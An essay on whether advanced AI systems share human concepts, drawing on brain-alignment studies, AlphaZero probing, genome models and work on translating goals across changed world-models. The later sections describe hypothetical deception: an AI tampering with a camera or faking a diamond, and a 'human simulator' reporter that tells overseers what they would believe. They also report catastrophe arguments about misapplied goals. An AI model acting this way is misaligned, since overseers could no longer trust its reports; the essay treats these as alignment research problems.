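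Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found more of an effect of model size. They asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. The models, in estimated order of size, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The larger models' ratings were closer to people's on eight dimensions, but the trend wasn't statistically significant for emotion or animacy.

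The words came from eight stories. Hong and colleagues had used sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to record one speaker telling the stories and then 22 people listening to them. They used the ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Both people's and models' ratings improved the predictions, and the larger models' ratings explained more of the activity that people's ratings explained. People and models differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues suggest that these depend on bodily and social experience, which text conveys only in part.

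The trend with size is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical test treats the 100 pairings of a model with a rater as separate observations, but there were only five models. GPT-3.5's categories were clearly the least human, and that one model may account for much of the slope. The sizes of the GPT models are not public, so Hong and colleagues treat the order as a rough ranking of capability. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.1.

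The ratings also show only that the models can recover the human categories, not that those categories are basic to them.

### Brain activity and the number of predictors

Researchers can compare a model with people without asking it questions, by using its vectors to predict activity in a reader's brain. They usually fit a linear regression, which weights each number in the vector so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the measured activity. Several studies have found that vectors from larger models give better predictions, which looks like evidence that these models represent language more as people do.

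But a longer vector also gives the regression more numbers to use. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested whether this explains the improvement in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. They first repeated the usual finding with 25 trained models, whose vectors had between 768 and 9,216 numbers. On three of five data sets, larger models predicted reading times or brain scans significantly better. One data set came from two experiments, and the larger one gave the regression only about 300 sentences per person to learn from.

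Lin and colleagues then tested untrained models, whose parameters were still random. On most of the data, larger untrained models also predicted better than smaller ones. Training improved larger models' predictions less than smaller models', and on most of the data the improvement disappeared at a few billion parameters.

This undermines the earlier evidence that larger models are more human, but doesn't prove that they are less human. The regression can explain only the predictable part of the activity, and a large random network may already capture some of what training would have contributed. The safest conclusion is that predictions from vectors of different lengths are weak evidence of human likeness without an untrained model for comparison.

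Other results still favour convergence. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for 36 language models and 0.53 for 594 vision networks. They didn't fit a regression, so Lin and colleagues' objection doesn't apply directly. However, they used CKA to measure similarity, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores rise with vector length. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the relationship held for both small and large vision networks. Among language models, similarity grew more slowly as performance improved.

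*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of brain scans and language models and judges that they support the Platonic hypothesis overall. But the review also includes Lin and colleagues' result, and another in which models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might meet, matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. If that is right, models gain most of their likeness to the brain early, and later improvements in capability add little.

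### Vision networks that became less like primates

At first, neural networks became better models of the brain as they improved at naming the objects in photographs. Their units became better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported that the trend had reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found the same pattern in three sets of data.

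Accuracy is usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons better, and the best accounted for about half the variation in those responses. Above that level, predictions got worse as accuracy rose. In a second set of data, on how neurons responded to different parts of a picture, a 2023 network that outperformed people at naming objects was no more like the monkey brain than a 2019 network.

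The third set came from a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other parts, including backgrounds and watermarks. Linsley and colleagues then trained networks to name objects while relying on the parts that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons better, so people can train neural networks to use more human features.

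Researchers still dispute the reversal. Bosch and colleagues still wrote in April 2026 that better performance doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the brain. But Shen and colleagues found that similarity to human brain scans kept rising even among the most accurate vision networks. The studies differ in species, kind of recording and measure of similarity, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

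Even if Linsley and colleagues are right, the networks still use human categories. A higher ImageNet score means that a network's labels match the labels people gave more often. The networks became better at applying human categories while using evidence less like the evidence people use, much as a tick finds mammals by the smell of butyric acid. People and networks identify the same animals as dogs in ordinary photographs, but they may classify unusual ones differently. Relying on a watermark isn't an improvement on human vision, since a watermark only gives information about where the picture came from.

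### Models learn from human text and labels

Almost all these models learned from material that people had written, photographed or labelled. A language model can learn that robins are birds because people write as if they are. Word2Vec could nearly match modern language models, which suggests that much of the information about human categories is in the text itself and that finding it doesn't take much intelligence.

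Colour shows how hard it is to separate the influence of reality from that of human perception. Huh and colleagues found that a model trained only on text arranges colours much as people perceive them, and that colours which occur together in photographs give roughly the same arrangement. They take this as a case of convergence on reality. But people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, and the cameras were built to suit human vision. Bosch and colleagues point out that bees see ultraviolet but not red. A learner with a bee's data might arrange the same flowers quite differently and be just as accurate.

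Labels have a similar effect. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied two networks trained on ImageNet, whose labels include kinds of cat, dog and car. Different pictures of cats produced similar patterns of activity in the networks, and the pattern for cats was closer to the one for dogs than to the one for cars. They then tested rangoli (South Asian decorative floor patterns) and microscope pictures, two groups that people recognise but ImageNet doesn't label. The activity varied much more within these groups, and the networks assigned the pictures to many unrelated categories.

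We would expect this if the networks got their tidy human categories from the labels. But the test is small, with only 100 pictures of each kind, and microscope pictures may simply vary more than pictures of cats.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers often try to make systems that reason and perform like people, and that this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar structures inside two models aren't enough to show that either represents reality.

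Similarity between models and people is therefore weak evidence that the world forces human categories on a good learner. Suppose we would expect a model trained on human text to resemble people with a probability of 0.9 if the world does force them, and 0.8 if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds should move only to about 53%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The differences are more surprising, since the models had so much human material to copy. A model may differ because it has outgrown a human category or because it never fully learned it. For emotion and animacy, incomplete learning seems more likely, because the models learned mostly from text and have no bodies. To find out whether a capable learner would arrive at human categories by itself, researchers need systems that learned without human examples, as some game-playing programs have.

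## What concepts are used by AI systems that already outperform people?

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but the early programs relied on knowledge that people had written into them. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games. It became stronger than any person at all three. If its concepts resemble people's, it can't have learned them from human play.

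A learner like this might keep some human concepts, drop others, add ones that people don't have, or do all three. It is hardest to show that a learner has dropped a concept, because researchers who can't find the concept in a network may have looked for it in the wrong way.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and the search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network.

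The researchers treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated ones, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose formulas people wrote by hand. For each concept they fitted a probe, which estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. They tested each probe on positions they hadn't used to fit it. The same method usually did much worse on the raw board and on an untrained network.

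Many human chess concepts became detectable in AlphaZero's network as it trained. According to the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues), a probe halfway through the network could account for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. When McGrath and colleagues used piece counts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations, the pieces' relative values were close to those taught to beginners. AlphaZero's evaluations depended on these values early in training, and on king safety and mobility only later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, described much the same order after studying games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero, when he hadn't yet seen the other results.

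Some of this agreement comes from the game itself. The rules define check, and AlphaZero's input lists the position of every type of piece. King safety and mobility aren't in the rules, so AlphaZero must have learned them, or something closely related, because they help it win. A successful probe can't distinguish between these two cases, because it shows only that a concept can be recovered from the network, not that the network reasons with it.

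AlphaZero's choice of first moves in chess developed differently from that of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and players later came to use a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and came to favor fewer of them. The effective number of first moves (the number of equally popular moves that would have the same entropy) rose from about one to between three and four in human games, and fell from 20 to about seven for AlphaZero.

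Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favoured the alternative. Yet the preprint reports that concepts developed very similarly in a second training run. Learners may therefore converge on concepts that help them win but still differ where neither choice gives an advantage.

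### Concepts that faded

A few human concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. The match with Stockfish's formula for threats rose and then fell. Stockfish's formula for material, which values the pieces on each side, also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

Even so, AlphaZero may have kept the concepts of threat and material. Stockfish's formula for material adjusts the value of pieces according to their position, and AlphaZero may have found better adjustments. The plain difference in piece counts became easier to decode in later layers. Probes could also detect whether a player could capture the queen or was about to be checkmated, so the network still represented particular threats, though it had probably revised how much they matter.

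A better candidate for a dropped concept is imbalance, Stockfish's score for how well a player's combination of pieces works together. Probes could read it from the early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no influence on AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may still use imbalance to calculate something else before discarding it. Probes also failed to find some concepts about pawns in any layer, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to their method, because each probe could use only a few of the network's numbers and pawns are spread over many squares.

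In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, becomes less human as it becomes more capable. They probed it for six concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes' accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but typically only 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. Random guessing would give 50%.

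The comparison covers only the early and late layers of one network, so it doesn't show how concepts change as networks get stronger. The late layers have to choose a move, and a network can use control of the centre to choose one without passing the concept on to its last layers.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Probes fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960. For knight outposts, advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. This is better evidence that the network's version of the concept is narrower than a person's. The network also plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so in this case concepts that differ from people's coincide with weaker play.

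### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues also searched AlphaZero's network for recurring patterns without specifying any human concepts, and couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tested whether people could learn concepts like these.

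The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve something it had learned recently. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activity, using as few neurons as possible, on which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They called this direction a concept, and used other positions where it separated good lines from bad ones as examples of that concept.

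Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they filtered them twice:

- Teachability: they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- Novelty: they tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave a closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

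Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
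| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because so few people took part. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would still be rises about 5% of the time.

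A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions for comparison, although the weaker network was trained on such solutions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles they were given usually had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters look for surprising moves all the time.

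One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and knight worth six. White still has the better position, but would be losing if Black's king had not been weakened.

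Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas where people wouldn't normally look for them. One grandmaster called part of another such plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly what the examples of this concept have in common, but the grandmaster's score on it rose from zero to two out of four. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can define it, much as children learn most of theirs.

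The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn. Some of the rejected candidates were probably noise, while others may have been useful but too hard to teach in this way.

### Genome models and the tree of life

Evo 2, an AI model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from more than 100,000 species. No person can do this by reading raw DNA. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work, found features inside Evo 2 that correspond to known biological structures, such as alpha helices, which are coils in proteins.

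Goodfire's researchers also compared how Evo 2 represents different bacteria. The vectors for different species lie on a curved surface, and the researchers measured distances along it, the way we measure the distance between two cities along the ground rather than through the Earth. Species further apart on the surface also tended to be further apart on the evolutionary tree. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, adds evidence that different models converge. GenomeOcean, a model trained separately on DNA collected from the environment, represents sequences in a way that corresponds closely to Evo 2's.

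Evo 2 may still not represent the tree of life. Related bacteria have similar proportions of the letters G and C, for example, so a model that tracked simple statistics like this would place relatives near one another too. The developers also added taxonomic labels to some of Evo 2's training sequences, so it may not have learned the relationships from DNA alone.

A stricter test would use the model's distances to build a tree and compare its branching order with that of the accepted tree. The order matters for the question of fish because a model that wrongly grouped the lungfish with the salmon would still get almost all the distances nearly right. By common estimates, the lungfish's line split from the cow's only about 20 million years after the salmon's did, and both splits happened over 400 million years ago.

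We also can't use bacteria to test whether a genome model represents clades rather than folk categories, because people had no folk categories for bacteria. A model that represented the clades of animals and plants could still recover *fish* by leaving out one branch, though *tree* would be much harder. But a model that learns only from DNA never has to predict what an animal looks like in the water or how much shade a plant gives. If it lacks these categories, that is because it never needed them for its predictions, not because it used them and then replaced them with better ones.

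### Concepts in AI-written mathematics

In 2026 AI systems began to solve major open problems in mathematics. On 11 September, a week after one of the biggest was solved, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI in mathematics. Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and connecting to others. The medallists complain that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new methods. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, had already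 called for action on AI in research. Michael Harris, a mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden declaration, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

A proof can establish a result without using the concept that would make the result understandable. Suppose we remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A computer can prove this is impossible by trying every arrangement. A person can prove it by noticing that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The second proof also works for any larger board with an even number of squares on each side. The computer would have to search again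 for each board, but a system with enough computing power to do that has less need to notice colour.

The declaration suggests that AI systems keep human concepts and add to them, though it doesn't examine the concepts in any particular proof. It describes the systems as building on a vast body of human work, and the problems are stated in human terms. It also mentions "AI-conceived ideas", which the medallists fear will never develop fully unless mathematicians take them up. They worry that nobody will do this work, but don't express doubt that mathematicians could.

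Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, but that some human work already does. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

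The comparison shows that a proof can be too long for one reader and still be part of mathematics. It is less reassuring about unfamiliar concepts, because people wrote those pages over decades and explained their ideas to one another as they went. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that machines produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always a residue of the work rather than its real product. If so, a correct proof is weak evidence that its author has better concepts. Stronger evidence would be mathematicians using a definition from an AI-written proof to prove something else.

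### Olah's conjecture

The AI researcher Chris Olah has suggested that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder to understand once they pass it. Hubinger (2019) describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the post is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat better ones are harder because they can't yet represent the right concepts and rely on muddled ones. Models near human level are easier again because they have clear concepts that people share, while stronger models form concepts that people lack.

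During training, probes of AlphaZero's network got better and then worse at recovering Stockfish's measures of threats and material, as we would expect if AlphaZero outgrew human concepts. The vision networks that became worse models of monkey brains as they got more accurate followed a similar course. But AlphaZero's piece values settled near the human ones, and the accuracy of the probe for Stockfish's overall score levelled off without falling. McGrath and colleagues didn't mark when in training AlphaZero overtook people, so we can't tell whether the decline began then.

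A model can also become less human and still be understandable. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found were rare in human games, yet world champions seem to have learned some of them within a few dozen puzzles. "Human level" can also mean either what one person can do or what scientists have achieved together. Evo 2 is far better than any person at reading raw DNA, but researchers compared it with an evolutionary tree that biologists had worked out over many years with instruments and computers. Evo 2's concepts may look familiar because scientists had already discovered them.

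The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the conjecture. A model that outperforms people may keep many basic human concepts, revise some others, and add new ones that people have to study to understand. Chess is also a favourable case for human understanding, because grandmasters and AlphaZero share the same board, rules and goal. People might find it much harder to learn the concepts of a system that observed things they can't see or pursued goals they don't share.

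## What happens to values stated in categories that a learner has outgrown?

Suppose an engineer who knows chemistry but no nuclear physics builds an AI agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In the agent's model, the world consists of indivisible atoms of different kinds, and a diamond is a set of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The agent then learns modern physics and switches to a model that predicts everything better but contains only quantum fields. Its rule for counting diamonds refers to indivisible carbon atoms, and the new model has none. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it has a way to apply its old goal in the new model.

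The diamond example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. Arbital is an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The article uses diamond because it seems easy to define. If we can't state even this goal in a way that still works after the learner revises its theory of physics, we are unlikely to manage it for happiness or freedom.

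An agent that kept the old counting rule would find no diamond in any possible future, so it would have no reason to prefer one future to another. Arbital also describes a failure in which an agent can consider only worlds made of classical atoms. The simplest such world that fits the results of quantum experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation.

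Most people would say instead that carbon atoms turned out to be nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep counting them. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a value) defends this response as the default. It argues that if people had valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that it consists of moving particles, they should go on valuing it, because something made of parts can still be valuable.

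This works well when one old thing turns out to be one new thing. It would be harder if people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as a single quality, because they would have to decide which of the two they cared about. Diamond raises the same problem. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and half of it decays to nitrogen about every 5,700 years. The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, but an engineer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have meant to include or exclude carbon-14.

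### Death and whales

People had to make a decision of this kind about death. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart, breathing and brain nearly always stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to say which mattered most. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating for days or longer after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors count such patients as dead, citing the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy that an obsolete definition could cause over obtaining organs for transplant.

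Physiology showed that the old signs of death don't always occur together, but it couldn't determine which sign should decide when doctors may switch off a ventilator or remove a heart. Lawmakers gave different answers. Most American states adopted a 1981 model law that counts a person as dead after permanently losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. New Jersey doesn't apply the brain standard to people who object on religious grounds. Japan's 1997 transplant law accepted brain death only for people who had agreed to donate organs. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead under the brain standard. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018.

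In 1993 Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody suggested replacing the search for a single moment of death with three separate questions: when doctors may stop treatment, when surgeons may take organs, and when an undertaker may begin work. Physicists similarly separated heat from temperature, but most laws still use a single category of death. People kept most of the values they had attached to death, such as the rule against removing a living person's heart. But they used other values to choose the new boundary, so an agent that knew only the medical facts could not have predicted their choice.

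Reclassifying whales did little at first to change how people treated them. Linnaeus classified them as mammals in 1758, but whalers killed nearly three million in the twentieth century. The whaling convention of 1946 still described whale stocks as great natural resources. The International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling only in 1982, after many populations had collapsed.

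The new category did help people write the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, which covers whales, seals, sea otters and polar bears, but not tuna or sharks. Americans might have cared less about whales if they had still thought of them as fish, but classifying them as mammals clearly wasn't enough to protect them.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposed a way for an agent to translate its goal automatically. The agent has an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁. Each has a finite number of states that the world could be in. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. Two kinds of table describe a model:

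- Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x.
- A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The goal assigns a value, U₀, to every old state. To value the new states, the agent needs a map, φ, that gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The value of a new state is then an average:

U₁(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

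De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. With good maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. For example, it can translate a new state into old ones, use the old model to predict an action's effect, and translate the result back. This gives nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The models should also predict the same sensor readings.

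De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), which is zero if Q gives the same probabilities as P and grows as Q becomes a worse guide to P. The agent looks for the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.

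De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search produced this map:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
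| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old goal gave a value of 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the others, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end. If the old goal had been to stand on old square 2, the translated goal would give 1 to new square 2 and about 0.5 to new square 3.

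The translation can't be perfect, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. In the new model, moving right from square 2 always leads to square 3. If the agent makes the same prediction by way of the old model, it gives square 3 a probability of only 28% and square 4 a probability of 72%. When the right answer is certain, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the probability that the approximation gave it, so this move adds

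log₂(1 ÷ 0.283) ≈ 1.8 bits

to the total that the agent is trying to minimise.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have the same sensors, actions and time steps. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior maps, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

A more basic limitation is that the method matches states by what they predict, and the programmer may have cared about something else. The right-hand end of the old corridor was also the fourth square from the left. If the programmer had chosen it because the fourth square had a power socket, the agent would now go to the wrong place. If the old model of chemistry had only one state for carbon, the method would probably give carbon-14 the same value as ordinary carbon, whatever the engineer would have wanted. And because each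 new value is an average of old ones, the agent could never conclude that a newly discovered state was better than the best state it already knew.

### Finding the diamond in a learned model

Anyone can read the tables in de Blanc's example, but a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and its developers don't know in advance which of them, if any, represent diamonds. According to Arbital, this problem will probably arise long before an AI system discovers new physics, because at any point in its training the system could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

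*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve a plan if the diamond still appears to be there. But some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must have information about the tampering to predict the video correctly.

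To get at this information, developers could train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can check its answers only in situations that people understand. Two very different reporters would pass every such check:

- A direct translator finds the diamond in the system's own model and states the result in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

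The two disagree only when a plan would fool people, which is when the answer matters. In the simplest case, the system's model records what is at every point in space, and a direct translator only has to check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the harder case, in which the system's model uses unfamiliar variables and someone has to work out how they correspond to human ones.

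Developers might favour the translator by rewarding simplicity, but only while the system's categories are close enough to ours. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason, which stays the same size however advanced the system becomes. Translation gets more complicated as the system's categories move further from ours, so beyond some point the human simulator is simpler. Developers could also try to teach people the system's categories to help them check harder cases. Christiano and colleagues answer that the best model for prediction may not include familiar categories such as *diamond* or *robber* at all.

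These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, so the counterexamples don't show how often it would fail. They think an AI system is unlikely to model everything as atoms while people think in terms of objects. They worry more about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind. They couldn't say whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

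Their argument weakens some of the encouraging evidence from existing systems. Probes have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but a similar probe fitted to people's answers about diamonds could do well in every test and still track only what people would say.

### Options that nobody had in mind

Even a system that understood every human category might have options that fit none of them well. We can't give examples of options that no person could think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy. His *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) presents seven imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants and do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts.

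In the first, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and an epidemic destroys the colonies. In the second, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them there. The ants couldn't have ruled this out, because they have no concept of a farm. In the fifth, people understand the fungus that is killing the ants, but may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can lead infected ants away but can't develop a fungicide.

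The last two memoirs are closest to the diamond problem. In one, the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that nobody may modify. People fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect ants, but can't take the ants to another planet, because an anthill there would have to be different. In the other, a council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood everything people understand. It decides that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from physics, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

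The analogy may exaggerate the difficulty. Ants can't learn new concepts from an explanation, but people can, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's. Conitzer considers the possibility that people will always be able to follow AI systems with effort and help, but sees no basis for being confident of it. People still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it, yet physicists can use it. People may likewise be able to judge some unfamiliar options by their consequences, without grasping them intuitively.

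### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

How serious these problems are depends partly on how much an advanced system's categories would differ from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that an AI system's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". John Wentworth, who helped develop the theorem about natural latents, expects most human concepts to have a fairly short translation into an advanced system's terms.

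Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, argues that the two disagree about how dangerous AI is mostly because they disagree about whether human concepts can be translated faithfully into an AI's concepts. If they can't, a powerful system can't reliably follow instructions. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own version of *human* and might replace us with something that fitted that version but took fewer resources. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, but gives Yudkowsky only about a 10–20% chance of being right about translation.

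Yudkowsky replied with a more moderate view. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI system, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about action, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Whether something is "easy to understand", for example, depends on who has to understand it. A system that never experiences effort might have no such category, or might have several in its place. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective.

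This reply narrows the disagreement considerably. *Diamond* should translate fairly well on either view, but *suffering* or *freedom* might not. One commenter objected that a reflective concept still consists of facts about people, which an outsider could learn as we might learn what another species finds easy. Another argued that any system that predicts people well will need to represent their values, because people act on them. These are good reasons to expect that an advanced system could work out what people value, even if it didn't use the categories in its other reasoning.

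Yudkowsky also suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether developers can reliably give a system any particular goal, even if a translation exists. Wentworth answered that the two of them probably didn't disagree much about that, because Wentworth doesn't expect present training methods to do it either.

### Knowing a category and acting on it

Another commenter asked why this should matter for such a capable system, since even one that modelled the world as quantum fields could predict how people would answer "Is this a diamond?" and use their answer. Wentworth replied that the system would still interpret its goal in its own terms. Being able to predict people's answers doesn't give it a reason to act on them.

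People often understand categories that don't guide what they do. An atheist can know which foods a religion forbids and still eat them. Similarly, an agent that valued only indivisible carbon atoms could identify every diamond in a jeweller's shop and have no interest in making more.

If developers make the predicted human answer part of the goal, the system acts as a human simulator, and a good enough fake would satisfy it. It would be better to ask what people would say after examining the stone with every available instrument, but for most plans nobody will carry out the examination. As another commenter pointed out, the system must then rely on its own idea of what a person would have said, with nobody to correct it.

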